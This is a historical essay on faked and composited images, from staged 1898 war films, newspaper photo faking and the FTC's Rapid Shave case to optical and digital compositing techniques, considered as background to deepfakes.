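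One of Shubert's examples is Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin, the magician who gave Méliès's theatre its name. In 1856 a French colonel brought him to Algiers to perform for Arab leaders, hoping to discredit local holy men who were said to work miracles. Robert-Houdin's memoir describes terrified spectators leaping from their seats and fighting to get out. His account sounds very much like the story of the train, and neither story is told by someone who ran. Shubert finds no reliable evidence that the shows had the political effect the French wanted.

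This objection makes it less certain that early audiences knew they were watching an illusion, though it does not revive the claim that they panicked. Most of the surviving evidence comes from the films themselves and from journalists, scientists and showmen, who were writing for effect or selling tickets. A film like *Les Cartes vivantes* shows what kind of viewer Méliès expected, but not who came. Kessler makes a similar point about Sadoul's phrase "gentleman in the stalls", which describes the films' style and is not evidence of anyone's experience. Nobody seems to have asked people leaving a fairground booth what they thought they had seen. The best-researched case is a film of a real train, made without camera tricks, so it is only indirect evidence about Méliès's audiences.

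People who knew they were at a show could also be fooled about which parts of it were pretend. At the Pan-American Exposition in Buffalo in 1901, visitors boarded a make-believe airship for a trip to the moon, an attraction that Gunning thinks was probably the most direct inspiration for Méliès's film. Many apparently believed they had really been in the air, though they can hardly have thought that the showgirls and costumed moon-dwellers at the other end were on the moon.

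Audiences in this period could know that a picture was a trick without knowing how it was done. Méliès worked hard to keep his methods secret, and mostly succeeded, but he did not hide that he was using tricks. Audiences could tell from the magic theatre, the magician's bow and the impossibility of what they saw on screen. Even a viewer who knew nothing about the show could recognise a filmed disappearance as a trick. Courtroom and street scenes were not obviously staged, but Méliès staged those too, in eleven short films about the Dreyfus affair in 1899 and a reconstruction of Edward VII's coronation in 1902.

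## Staged newsreels, faked news photographs and advertising, 1898 to 1965

A battle film, unlike a film of a vanishing lady, shows events that could really happen. Viewers could therefore learn only from the title, the advertising or the showman whether it had been shot at the battle. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, film sellers often withheld this information or lied about it.

### Model ships and borrowed battleships

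American film companies had been losing customers as the novelty of moving pictures wore off, but the crisis over Cuba brought people back. After the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, theatres wanted pictures of it. The Biograph company had none, but a few months earlier it had filmed two other battleships, the *Iowa* and the *Massachusetts*. As *Commercial Warfare and the Spanish-American War* recounts, Biograph relabelled this film *Battleships "Maine" and "Iowa"*, and a Chicago audience stood up and cheered. Another company filmed a sister ship and passed the film off as one of the *Maine* in Havana before the explosion. Both companies showed unaltered film of real warships under false titles.

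Genuine footage from Cuba was expensive and hard to get. Biograph's first trip there cost about a thousand dollars. William Paley, filming for Edison, recorded mules swimming ashore and soldiers building a road, then set off by wagon for the army's headquarters near Santiago. The wagon broke down, and after he spent a rainy night in the open, his camera no longer worked. He was seriously ill when he reached New York.

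Staging a battle at home was much easier. On 19 May, less than three weeks after the American victory at Manila Bay, J. Stuart Blackton and Albert E. Smith of the new American Vitagraph company bought two naval books, some gunpowder and a supply of film. According to Bennett's *The Battle of Manila Bay*, they then worked on the roof of their New York office, where they pasted photographs of ships to pieces of wood, floated them in a tray of water and set off pinches of gunpowder for the explosions. Blackton later posed as an eyewitness in an illustrated lecture on the battle.

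Edward Amet of Waukegan, Illinois, made more elaborate naval battles with miniatures. To explain how a cameraman could have filmed the fighting, he advertised *Bombardment of Matanzas* as shot with a new "telescopic lens" that took accurate pictures "at very long range". He also claimed to have cut 600 feet of film of the engagement down to the best 100, as someone with real footage might have done. The projectors of the time flickered badly enough to hide some of the fakery.

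In Philadelphia, Sigmund Lubin staged land battles and advertised them as "Just Received from the Battlefield". The Edison company was less brazen. In its special catalogue of May 1898, quoted in a Library of Congress essay on the war films, it was selling Paley's films and promised "absolutely true and accurate details" of the army's preparations. But its later catalogues described staged scenes in much the same tone as real ones. Traum und Exzess' *Shooting. 50 feet. $7.50* (2017) reproduces the entry for a film in which Spanish soldiers line Cubans up against a wall and shoot them. In it, the company praises the flash of the rifles and the drifting smoke but does not mention that it had staged the execution, probably in New Jersey.

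In May 1899 Edison used the New Jersey National Guard to stage several more battles. According to the Library of Congress record for *Skirmish of Rough Riders*, the guardsmen played Theodore Roosevelt's cavalry in the hills near West Orange. They acted out a battle of the Philippine war in the same hills that month for a film the Library catalogues as *Advance of Kansas Volunteers at Caloocan*. Edison's catalogue called it "one of the best battle pictures ever made". A showman could have read that as praise for a good re-enactment or for a brave cameraman, and nothing else in the description indicated which was right.

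Biograph was open about at least one substitution. It could not get the captain of the *Maine* or the American consul general in Havana to pose, so it filmed stand-ins "in counterpart". A newspaper that knew this still described the "counterfeit presentment" as "highly instructive", so admitting the trick evidently did not have to ruin a film's reception.

Most of these descriptions, like the heading in Méliès's catalogue, were meant for showmen. The travelling exhibitor Lyman Howe assembled a naval history of the war that began with the *Maine* before she left New York, continued with a faked picture of her explosion and a few real warships, and ended with Amet's model battles. An audience that recognised the warships as real had good reason to think the battles were real too. It is not known how many people did. Newspapers reported that audiences cheered and hissed a great deal, and that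 people in Rochester threw potatoes at a picture of a Spanish cruiser, but people can also react this way to something they know is a re-enactment.

### A coronation filmed in advance

Méliès staged news films of his own, including scenes from the Spanish-American War, and generally sold them as reconstructions. His most ambitious one showed the coronation of Edward VII, and he filmed it for the Warwick Trading Company of London before the ceremony took place. The king's illness then delayed the real coronation from June to August 1902.

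Méliès filmed his version of the coronation before the ceremony took place, and the advertising was frank about its being a re-creation. Biograph distributed it in the United States under a title that began with "Reproduction". According to the company's summary, preserved in TCM's *Reproduction, Coronation Ceremonies*, "accomplished actors and actresses" played the king, the royal family and the clergy. Méliès had followed the official published order of service and copied the robes, the regalia and the Abbey as closely as he could. He had included only the parts of the ceremony that involved some action. Biograph said it aimed to show the scene to the millions who could not be there.

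According to a remark in the archive of Canada's National Film Board, however, the film was so realistic that it "fooled the public". The archive gives no evidence for this, and Biograph's summary is evidence against any intention to deceive. Some viewers may still have been fooled, because a showman could buy a film sold as a reproduction and advertise it as the real thing, as happened with some of Méliès's other reconstructions. Showmen also changed what the films were supposed to show. A British advertisement for his *Execution of a Spy* (1897), set during the war between Greece and Turkey, identified the victim as a Greek spy, while exhibitors in Germany and the Netherlands announced a Turkish one. A description in a distributor's catalogue could easily be lost before the film reached viewers, as the metadata attached to a file can be today.

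### How "faking" became an insult

At first, newspapers were not much stricter than film companies. Until the 1880s they could not print photographs directly, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Newspapers continued to embellish pictures after half-tone printing made direct reproduction possible. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered all photographs "to a greater or lesser degree". In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine said, "Everybody 'fakes'." As late as 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he admired "legitimate faking", which he thought could express a spiritual truth that a literal picture missed.

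Habgood-Coote summarises the historian Andie Tucher's account of how the word "fake" changed its meaning, beginning with written journalism. In the 1880s reporters commonly invented details to add colour to a story, and "faking" was a neutral name for the technique. By the late 1890s they were presenting themselves as a profession committed to facts, and "fake" had become a term of abuse for work that fell short of that commitment.

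News photographers based their claim to be trusted partly on the camera, which mechanically recorded what was in front of it, and partly on their public commitment to the truth. They also called colleagues who manipulated pictures "fakers", which made refusing to manipulate them a mark of belonging to the profession. Art photographers had no reason to accept this rule. In 1903 Edward Steichen argued that every photograph was a fake "from start to finish", because a purely impersonal one was practically impossible.

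In his essay for Cardiff University, Habgood-Coote suggests that the American illustrated papers of the 1880s and 1890s are perhaps the best historical model for a world full of deepfakes. He argues that if the gloomier predictions about deepfakes were right, readers of those papers should have stopped trusting newspaper photographs in general. Instead, according to Tucher, photographers settled on norms against manipulation and became what later generations called photojournalists.

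This is encouraging, but most of the evidence is about what journalists and photographers said to one another, and little comes from readers. The change also took decades, and Habgood-Coote dates the decline of manipulation to after the 1930s. Better printing and faster cameras meanwhile reduced the need to touch up pictures by hand, so the new norms may not fully explain the decline.

The philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom Habgood-Coote quotes, argues that people still trust photographs in the digital period because of such norms. In news and similar work, he writes, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished". For punishment to deter faking, there must be a publisher whom people can identify, a rule against faking, and a penalty greater than the gain from it. A newspaper prints its name on every copy, so if a picture turns out to be false, readers know whom to blame. Rival papers have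 an interest in exposing the fake, and the editor can dismiss the photographer. Readers who cannot spot a fake themselves can rely on knowing which paper printed the picture and having some idea of how that paper behaves, much as a jury relied on the witness who vouched for a photograph.

### Composographs

In the 1920s and 1930s, the *New York Evening Graphic* openly illustrated scandals with "composographs", composite pictures of moments its photographers had not been able to record. The staff photographed actors posed on a set, then pasted in the faces of the real people from stock photographs. Appert had made his scenes of the Paris Commune in nearly the same way half a century earlier.

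One composograph, from 28 January 1927, illustrated the separation of Edward "Daddy" Browning, a wealthy New Yorker, from his teenage wife, "Peaches". Its caption, "Mad as a Scene from the House of Usher", after Edgar Allan Poe's horror story, suggested how readers should feel about the marriage but didn't disclose that the picture was a collage. "Composograph" is a fairly honest name for a composite, at least for readers who saw and understood it, but Habgood-Coote writes that the newspaper presented the pictures as genuine.

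Many of the *Graphic*'s composographs were sexualised pictures of women, and the paper was nicknamed "the porno-Graphic". Its poor reputation for accuracy may have protected the rest of the press, because readers could distrust the *Graphic* without distrusting every newspaper. Habgood-Coote points out that the images still spread contempt for women, even though the paper was not a reliable source of news. He regards them as a precedent for pornographic deepfakes, which can also humiliate the person shown without convincing anybody.

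### Fakes without a penalty

The *Graphic* worked in a trade that had a rule against faking. The film companies of 1898 put their names on their products, but no comparable rule applied to them. In July of that year Edison sued Blackton and Smith, the makers of the Manila Bay film. Two of the suits were for infringing Edison's patents, and the third was for copying Paley's films, which were real footage. Nobody sued them over the battle they had staged in a tray, which had helped them get into better theatres. They settled by becoming Edison licensees, and the Edison company agreed to sell prints of their original films.

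Under Stalin, the Soviet state itself faked photographs. A well-known photograph from 1937 shows Stalin beside the Moscow–Volga canal with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police. After Yezhov fell from power and was shot in 1940, retouchers removed him and painted canal water in his place. They also removed Leon Trotsky from a photograph of Lenin addressing troops in Moscow in 1920.

Everyone knew that the Soviet state published these pictures, but the state also controlled the courts and every other newspaper. People who kept the unaltered versions risked punishment, so the artist Aleksandr Rodchenko blacked out the faces of purged officials in his own copy of a book about Uzbekistan that he had designed. Decades later the British collector David King published many retouched Soviet photographs beside the originals, but by then exposure could do little harm to the people responsible.

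Cases like these limit what we can conclude from Tucher's history. Professional norms restrain people who want to stay in the profession and who work where others are free to expose them. Neither condition applies to an anonymous forger or a government with a captive press. The norms were also probably less effective than they appear from the known cases, since nobody can count the fakes that editors and readers never discovered.

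### The sandpaper that was plexiglass

A public authority did regulate American advertisers. In 1959 Colgate-Palmolive promoted its shaving cream Rapid Shave with three one-minute television commercials, each containing a "sandpaper test". An announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturising power. Someone spread it on what looked like tough, dry sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved the surface clean. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Sandpaper Test*, the commercial then cut to the football player Frank Gifford lathering his face.

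The "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper of that type, but only after soaking it for about 80 minutes. Colgate said it had avoided real sandpaper because of the limits of photography, which was true but incomplete. Sandpaper did look like plain coloured paper on the television screens of the time.

In January 1960 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, issued a complaint against Colgate and its advertising agency, Ted Bates. The FTC's hearing examiner dismissed the case because he thought neither the soaking time nor the plexiglass would matter to the public. The commissioners overruled him in December 1961 and found two deceptions, the false impression of speed and the use of plexiglass. Colgate and Bates eventually stopped contesting the first but kept fighting the second, and an appeals court twice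 sided with them before the case reached the Supreme Court.

Writing for the majority in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, Chief Justice Earl Warren (1965) accepted the FTC's finding that the commercials made three claims to viewers: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that someone had done an experiment to verify this, and that the viewer was watching that experiment. To isolate the dispute, he assumed that the first two were true, leaving only the third, which was plainly false.

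The companies replied that such a false impression hurts nobody. They argued that someone who buys shaving cream wants to know what it will do and does not care how the advertiser made the picture. The appeals court had agreed that viewers suffer no injury if the only untruth is presenting an artificial substance as the real one. The argument is reasonable, but it would also excuse many faked pictures of real events.

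Warren answered by comparing the advertisement to an invented testimonial from a respected person and a false claim that a laboratory has certified a product. A seller may not use either, even if the product is as good as the testimonial or certificate would suggest, because he is telling the public that it can rely on something more than his word. In the sandpaper test, the advertiser led viewers to think that they could rely on their own eyes. The Court therefore held that the undisclosed use of plexiglass was a material deception, regardless of whether the cream could shave sandpaper. Misleading viewers about how a picture was made could be unlawful even if the claim that the picture supported was true.

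Deciding which props remained legal was harder. The FTC's first order was so broad that it seemed to ban them all. Its lawyer told the appeals court that a celebrity could not praise a brand of iced tea while drinking something that only looked like tea. In 1963 the FTC issued a narrower order, which banned only tests, experiments or demonstrations that an advertiser presented as actual proof of a claim important to the sale, but that were not genuine because of an undisclosed mock-up.

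The appeals court still could not see how the sandpaper differed from a scoop of mashed potato standing in for ice cream. Warren thought the difference was clear. A commercial may show happy actors eating mashed potato as if it were ice cream, because the potato is not there to prove anything. But if the commercial invites viewers to see the ice cream's "rich texture and full color" for themselves, and perhaps to compare it with a rival brand, the potato becomes false evidence. Both commercials could use the same prop and even the same close-up, but the second is deceptive because it presents the picture as proof.

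The companies also complained that it would be impractical to tell viewers that a demonstration was simulated. Warren thought it "inconceivable" that the "ingenious advertising world" could not find a way, and that if it could not, television was the wrong medium for such demonstrations. The order did not specify the wording or size of a notice, and the Court did not consider whether viewers would read one.

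The remedy was slow. More than five years passed between the complaint about the one-minute commercial and the ruling, and the order mainly governed what the companies could do next. But the FTC could easily identify who was responsible, because the commercial was meant to make people remember the name Rapid Shave.

Advertisers could not easily shift the blame to the people who made their commercials, either. Later in 1965, in *Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, an appeals court applied the Colgate ruling to commercials for car windows that had been filmed through an open window instead of the glass. The court upheld the Commission's order against the company, even though the company argued that it had asked for a fair commercial and that an independent film producer had used the open window without its knowledge.

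## Combining images on film, 1907 to the 1980s

Chief Justice Warren's reasoning would place no limit on the many stand-ins that film studios used, because studios do not present the pictures in a feature film as proof of anything. According to *Magic Mirrors* (Loew, 2015), most film tricks before the 1920s showed supernatural events or impossible feats, as Méliès's did. During that decade, studios began to use tricks mainly to imitate ordinary places cheaply, and hoped that nobody would notice. *Trick Photography* (1926) reports that every large film company had its own trick and miniature departments by then.

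### Paint, masks and mirrors

The glass shot puts a painting between the camera and the scene. Norman Dawn, a young American photographer, learned it in 1905, when he had to photograph a Los Angeles building with a light pole in front of it. A colleague suggested hiding the pole by painting something on a sheet of glass in front of the camera, so Dawn painted a tree. In 1907 he filmed *Missions of California* at the state's old Spanish missions, some of them badly decayed, and painted the missing parts of the buildings on glass.

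A camera has a single viewpoint, so a painted roof two metres from the lens can line up exactly with a real wall fifty metres away. The camera has to stay still, and the actors must keep below the painted part or their heads will disappear behind it. The painter also has to finish the work on location.

Dawn's next method, the in-camera matte, let him do the painting after the shoot. For a shot in the comedy *Oriental Love* (1917), he masked part of the view with a matte, filmed the rest, and left the film undeveloped. He also shot spare footage of the same scene. In the studio he developed a piece of this footage and viewed it through the camera while he painted a temple to fit. He left the painting black wherever the real scene would appear, and this black area served as the counter-matte, the reverse of the first mask. Then he ran the original film through the camera again to film the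 painting. The temple filled the part that the matte had kept dark, and the black area left the rest unchanged. The result was as sharp as any other shot because the film wasn't copied, but a mistake on the second pass would ruin the footage of the actors.

Ransom Center Magazine (2010) credits Dawn with 861 effects in more than 80 films. But Weiberg (2016), in *Image as Collective*, a history of optical effects in Hollywood, points out that the main accounts of Dawn's career all rely on his own notes and interviews. Dawn also claimed to have used a German mirror trick as early as 1912, but Loew could not identify the film.

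In Germany, the painter and set decorator Eugen Schüfftan devised a trick using a mirror. He placed it at 45 degrees in front of the camera and removed the silver from part of it. The camera filmed the actors through the clear glass, while the remaining silver reflected a model or photograph placed to one side. The mirror was so close to the lens that it was out of focus, which blurred the join.

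Alfred Hitchcock used the Schüfftan process for nine shots in the final sequence of *Blackmail* (1929), set in the British Museum, where the light was too poor for filming. His crew took still photographs there with thirty-minute exposures, turned them into transparencies about the size of a large book, and lit them from behind. The actors then performed on a stage with hardly any set. Hitchcock later said he had used the process without the studio heads' knowledge. Loew rejects this story because the studio held the rights to the process.

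### Projected backgrounds

In rear projection, the actors stand in front of a translucent screen while a projector behind it shows a film of the background. The camera records both at once, and its shutter has to open in step with the projector's. The technique became practical around 1930, when studios had more sensitive film and synchronised motors for sound recording.

According to a report by the engineers' society, 65 per cent of *State Fair* (1933), about a farming family's trip to the fair in Iowa, consisted of process scenes. In one shot the son, played by Norman Foster, strolls past the tents for nearly forty seconds. Foster was walking on a treadmill in front of a screen while extras and props crossed between him and the camera. The director had filmed the real fairground with a wide-angle lens, and the cameraman Hal Mohr recalled having to build a hog pen that tapered absurdly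 towards the back to match the perspective. In places the people on the screen still look larger than the people on the set.

Rear projection records the foreground and the projected background in a single exposure, so the negative contains no join for an examiner to find. Someone who photographs a screen with a camera that signs its files also takes advantage of capturing the whole image in one exposure.

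### The optical printer

An optical printer is a projector and a camera that face each other on a rigid base. The camera photographs developed film one frame at a time, and the operator can enlarge part of the picture, shift it, mask it or join it to another.

At RKO, Linwood Dunn used an optical printer extensively on *Citizen Kane* (1941). When Kane's wife makes her opera debut, the camera seems to rise in one movement from the stage, past the hanging scenery, to two stagehands on a catwalk. RKO filmed the bottom and top of the shot on separate sets and the middle as a miniature. Dunn joined them with two wipes, transitions in which one picture pushes another off the screen, and timed each to the speed of the camera.

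In 1943 Dunn said that about half of the film had gone through his printer, including many scenes that looked normal. He later raised the figure to three-quarters. He had a reason to give a high number, since the film's cinematographer, Gregg Toland, had received most of the praise.

### A clown in front of a blue screen

A fixed matte works only as long as the actors stay on their side of the line. A travelling matte is a mask that changes shape in every frame to follow the actor. Frank Williams, who patented one version in 1918, filmed actors against a black background and copied the result onto high-contrast film until each actor became a silhouette. But dark clothes disappeared into the background, and a German trade editor asked how anyone could get a silhouette from a clown in a black-and-white checked costume. Workers often had to correct the mattes by hand, and Williams admitted that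 a scene could take up to six weeks.

Colour film offered a way round this, which *The Thief of Bagdad* (1940) used on a large scale. Suppose the clown has to walk down a street in Paris. One crew films the empty street, and in the studio the clown walks in front of an evenly lit blue screen. The laboratory makes two black-and-white versions of his shot, one using only red light and the other only blue. The checks look the same in both, but the screen is dark in the red version and bright in the blue one.

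Next, the laboratory lays a negative of the red version over a positive of the blue version. The white checks are black on the negative and the black checks are black on the positive, so the two layers together make the whole clown opaque. Only the screen area is clear on both. Skin and grey cloth let a little light through, but copying the pair onto high-contrast film turns everything either black or clear.

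The laboratory now has four strips to print from:

- the background, a positive of the street;
- the foreground, a positive of the clown in front of the blue screen;
- the matte, a black silhouette of the clown on clear film;
- the counter-matte, a clear hole in the shape of the clown on black film.

The operator loads the street and the matte into the optical printer together and photographs them onto fresh negative film. This records the street with an unexposed gap in the shape of the clown. The operator rewinds the negative and runs it again, this time with the foreground and the counter-matte, which blocks the blue screen and lets only the clown through into the gap. The laboratory develops the negative and makes the final print from it. (Computers later replaced the two mattes with a number for each pixel.)

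If the counter-matte sits slightly too far to the right, a sliver along the clown's left side receives no light on either pass. It stays clear on the negative and becomes a dark line on the print. A sliver along his right side receives light on both passes and prints as a bright line. Weiberg found this pattern around the driver in a car chase in *Manslaughter* (1922), an early film made with the Williams process. A frame of 35 mm film is about 22 mm wide, so on a screen ten metres across, even a shift of a fiftieth of a millimetre makes a line nine millimetres wide.

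For *Mary Poppins* (1964), Disney filmed the actors in front of a white screen lit by sodium-vapour lamps, which give off yellow light in a very narrow range of wavelengths. A prism in the camera sent the sodium light to a strip of black-and-white film and the rest to colour film. This recorded the matte during the performance, so the laboratory did not have to construct it from copies. Actors could wear blue, and fine details such as hair and veils survived much better.

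Shiny objects still reflected the blue screen, which left holes in the matte. For *Firefox* (1982), Jonathan Erland coated the model aircraft with a substance that glowed under ultraviolet light, so that the matte could be made from the model's own glow.

### What gave composites away

Matte lines were one of several traces that a careful viewer might spot. Most of these examples come from Weiberg.

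| Trace | Cause | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright line around an actor | Mattes out of position, shrunken film, silhouettes that spread with each copy | Pins to hold the film in the camera and printer, hand retouching, sodium-vapour mattes |
| Background that trembles behind the actors | Camera, printer and projector gripping the film by different perforations | The same perforations at every stage |
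| Coarse grain and harsh contrast | Repeated copying | Fine-grain film for backgrounds from 1932, effects on the original negative, larger negatives for the effects in *Star Wars* (1977) |
| Bright centre and dim edges in a projected background | Uneven light through the screen | A cellulose screen that cut the bright spot by more than half |
| Light or tone that does not match | Separate filming of actors and background | Test exposures, or a card with known shades of grey photographed in the scene for the painter to copy |
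| Flat or lifeless background | A painting, or a screen close behind the actors | Drifting clouds and smoke, objects moving in the foreground, deliberate blur |

These remedies often created new problems. A brighter projector allowed a larger screen, for instance, but directors then wanted larger sets, which needed still more light. In 1939 Paramount was combining the beams of three projectors on one screen.

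### Unnoticed or undetectable

Another shot from *Citizen Kane* is the most embarrassing case for expert viewers. A glass and spoon stand close to the camera, Kane's wife lies in bed behind them after taking an overdose, and Kane bursts through a door at the back. The French critic André Bazin praised the scene in 1947 and 1950 for presenting the event in a single shot. He thought this was more realistic than the usual series of close-ups because viewers could choose where to look.

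In the early 1980s the film scholar Robert Carringer noticed that the glass and the door are sharp while the woman between them is blurred. An ordinary lens cannot do this in one exposure, because sharpness falls off gradually on either side of the distance it is focused on, so the shot had to be a composite of two exposures. The blur had been visible for some forty years. Bazin knew a good deal about film technique, but he had no reason to suspect a trick in a quiet bedroom scene.

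In *Silver Comes Through* (1927), a horse leaps from a moving train. Earl Theisen, a museum curator who wrote about film technique, wrote in 1934 that censors in one American state objected to the scene until somebody explained that the horse had never jumped. *Movie Tricks of 1934* (Edwards, 2023) reprints his account. Theisen does not name the state, and his article was a tribute to trick photographers, so the story is only weak evidence that the effect fooled people.

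Recognising a trick shot was often easier than working out how it was done. The giant ape in *King Kong* (1933) was obviously an effect, but when a film student, Harrison Hilfinger, wrote a thesis on the film in 1942, people in the industry would not discuss its effects with him. He had to rely partly on three viewings, and later research refuted several of his observations. Weiberg has the same difficulty with a shot from *Beyond the Rocks* (1922) that combines a woman in white and a woman in black with a filmed background, because neither the picture nor Williams's patent explains how Williams made the matte.

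So "undetectable" is too strong for many of the best-known composites, although "unnoticed" may be fair. Nobody can say how often viewers noticed them. Weiberg finds no reliable sources on how audiences of the period perceived these images, and an old rear-projection shot that looks false today may not have looked false in 1933. The known cases also leave out any composite that nobody has yet recognised.

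Studio paperwork sometimes reveals more about how a shot was made than the picture does. The records of *The Conquerors* (1932) list 400 feet of film for projection and a day's work for a projectionist, which helps identify the composites in a train crash. Records can also correct people's memories. Dunn said that he thought of adding a miniature statue to a scene in *Citizen Kane* only after the shoot, but a production report shows that a miniature had been part of the plan. These papers document the images' provenance, but the studio kept them in its files when it sent the prints to cinemas.

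### Secrets and publicity

Studios' policies on secrecy varied. In 1909 J. Stuart Blackton and Albert E. Smith, who had staged the Battle of Manila Bay in a tray of water, explained the mirror trick behind their film *Princess Nicotine* in *Scientific American*. *Oriental Love* credited Dawn on screen as "cina-luminist", and the distributor's magazine praised his "marvellous Aladdin photographic trick". Yet Loew describes the period's trick techniques as closely guarded secrets that cinematographers regarded as personal assets. Schüfftan, unusually, patented his process in at least eight countries and sold it as a product.

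As tricks moved into realistic scenes, the film industry became more reserved about them. Williams told fellow engineers in *Trick Photography* (1928) that Hollywood had replaced that name with "special process work". Theisen wrote that effects artists received no credit because producers "are selling romance" and credit would spoil the realism. A 1933 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported that nearly every film contained a glass shot but that the artists kept this secret. Even engineers had trouble learning the details. *Trick and Process Cinematography*, a paper in their own journal, complained that most articles discussed the importance of the work and very few explained how to do it.

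Some of the secrecy was unintentional. According to *The Special Effects Cinematographer*, an article from the American Society of Cinematographers, writers and directors tended either to ignore their own trick department or to think it could do anything. One studio kept a reel of sample shots to educate its staff.

*King Kong* shows how a studio could advertise an effect while protecting the method. *How King Kong Was Filmed (Or Not)* (Edwards, 2021) examines magazine coverage from 1933. A promotional feature in *The Hollywood Reporter* called the film the "most sensational exhibition of camera tricks" ever, but explained none of them. *Movie Classic* described fairly accurately how the animator moved the ape a fraction of an inch between frames. When its reporter asked about a harder shot, the producer and co-director Merian Cooper said the secret was not his to divulge. *Screen Book* printed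 diagrams that wrongly showed a man in an ape suit crawling along a model skyscraper laid flat on the floor. Edwards suspects that Cooper encouraged such stories, though the only evidence is the article itself.

*Movie Classic* also said it would not have revealed the inside story if the film had been other than "an obvious excursion into fantasy". Under that rule, magazines would explain only the effects that viewers had already recognised, leaving out those that passed for real.

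Not everyone kept these methods secret. In 1923 the *Popular Mechanics* article "How the Moving-Picture Camera Lies" explained that the makers of *The Hunchback of Notre Dame* had built the cathedral front only to just above the doors and added the towers with a miniature near the camera. A 1930 newspaper article in Papers Past described a glass shot step by step and named two films that used the method. Readers could therefore learn that studios faked buildings, but rarely whether a particular building in a current film was real. Secrecy declined from the late 1970s, after *Star Wars*, as publishers sold illustrated books about special effects to the general public.

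### Effects and the newsreel

Readers of these articles had some reason to look at newsreels differently, because cinemas showed newsreels and feature films in the same programmes. *Citizen Kane* includes an imitation newsreel about its fictional hero, and the film-makers scratched parts of it to look like old footage. It showed viewers how easily a studio could copy a newsreel's style and even the wear on the film.

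It is unclear whether such knowledge reduced trust in real newsreels. Magazines and studio files record what film-makers disclosed, but not what viewers believed. Researchers would have had to ask people how far they trusted newsreels before and after they learned about composites, or compare people who knew about them with people who did not. Ticket sales do not measure this trust, because most people bought tickets to see the feature.

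## Digital compositing and the predicted end of photographic evidence, 1982 to 2016

Composites made on optical printers had grain, matte lines and trembling backgrounds because every stage involved photographing one piece of film onto another. From the late 1970s, computer scientists worked out how to use arithmetic to combine pictures instead. Publishers bought machines that could retouch a press photograph without visible traces, and by 1985 some writers were predicting that photographs would soon prove nothing.

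### A fourth number for every pixel

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. At the New York Institute of Technology in the winter of 1977–78, Ed Catmull and Alvy Ray Smith added a fourth number, alpha, for how much of the pixel an object covers. It runs from 0, where the background shows through completely, to 1, where the object hides it, and serves the same purpose as a film matte. Smith (1995), in *Alpha and the History of Digital Compositing*, recalls that Catmull was testing a slow program that had to redraw an object every time he changed the background. If the file also stored the object's coverage, he could draw the object once and lay it over any background. Smith had the software ready by the next morning. The memory for the extra number cost $60,000, which he thinks is why nobody had done it before.

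The computer works out each pixel of the composite with the formula

C = αF + (1 − α)B

where F is the foreground colour, B the background colour and C the result. Suppose the edge of an actor's sleeve covers three-quarters of a pixel, so that α = 0.75. If the sleeve has a brightness of 200 and the background 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 150 + 10 = 160. The computer does this separately for red, green and blue.

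If a mask can only be on or off, each pixel along an edge must be either 200 or 40, and a sloping edge looks like a staircase. Smith remembers the effects director Richard Edlund immediately spotting the steps in a high-resolution sample from another company and rejecting the work, though some people thought a fine enough grid would hide them. Besides smoothing edges, fractional mask values allow for hair, glass and the blur of fast movement.

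*Compositing Digital Images* (Porter and Duff, 1984) calls this operation "over" and lists it as one of twelve ways to combine two pictures. The formula was already in common use, but Porter and Duff, working at Lucasfilm, improved on it by storing the foreground already multiplied by alpha. In the example, the file would hold 150 instead of 200, and the computer would only need to add a quarter of the background. This saved a good deal of computing time when multiplication was slow.

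Film-makers usually combine more than two layers. In 1980 Bruce Wallace and Marc Levoy, who were working on cartoons at Hanna-Barbera, found how to merge two partly transparent layers into one that is itself partly transparent. In a 2001 note on Wallace's *Merging and Transformation of Raster Images for Cartoon Animation* (1981), Levoy explained that the layers can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order from front to back.

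If the artist adds haze in front of the sleeve, with a brightness of 100 and an alpha of 0.5, the finished pixel becomes 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 160 = 130. Merging the haze and the sleeve first gives the same result. Their stored colour is 50 + 0.5 × 150 = 125, and together they cover 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 of the pixel, so over the background they give 125 + 0.125 × 40 = 130. The artist can therefore keep the merged pair and try it against different backgrounds.

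On film, so much copying would have ruined the picture. The hundredth copy of a digital file contains the same numbers as the first, so adding a layer no longer made the picture worse. The matte also can't slip out of line with the actor, as a strip of film could, because alpha is stored in the same pixel as the colour. Studios still lost some quality when they scanned film into the computer and printed the result back onto film, and a badly made matte leaves a fringe in any medium.

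It also left less evidence for an examiner to find. Once the artist has merged and discarded the layers, an examiner cannot tell from a pixel value of 160 that it was mixed from 200 and 40. An equal mix of 220 and 100 would give the same value, and so would a photograph of a grey wall. The examiner has to compare different parts of the picture and look for shadows, reflections or noise that do not match.

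### A dinosaur and a president

The best-known early uses of these techniques were in *Jurassic Park* (1993) and *Forrest Gump* (1994). Prince uses both films to explain what he calls perceptual realism. An image is perceptually realistic if its light, texture, movement and space match viewers' experience of the world, whether or not a camera recorded what it shows.

The animators of *Jurassic Park* made its dinosaurs remarkably convincing. They worked out how the dinosaurs should walk by studying elephants, rhinos, ostriches and Komodo dragons. When the velociraptors hunt two children through a kitchen, their reflections move across the metal worktops. Computer-generated objects can pass through one another, so the animators had to make the 24 animals in a stampeding herd look as though they were trying not to collide. Even so, no adult needed a label to know that the dinosaurs were not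 real.

In *Forrest Gump*, President Kennedy speaks lines written for the film to the hero, played by Tom Hanks. Technicians scanned archive footage of Kennedy, repainted his mouth to fit the new dialogue, and added highlights to his face where the jaw and muscles would have moved. Viewers can tell from general knowledge that the dinosaur is fake, but to tell that Kennedy's words are fake, they have to know what he really said or know that they are watching a comedy. Someone who came across the clip on its own might know neither.

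Prince puts both images in the same category, since each gives the viewer accurate visual cues about something that never happened. This is a reasonable explanation of why they look real. But the altered archive footage is much more worrying as possible false evidence, because most of what it shows is a genuine record of a real person. The same film also contains effects that give viewers no reason for suspicion. For example, Hanks and his opponents played table tennis without a ball, and animators added one afterwards.

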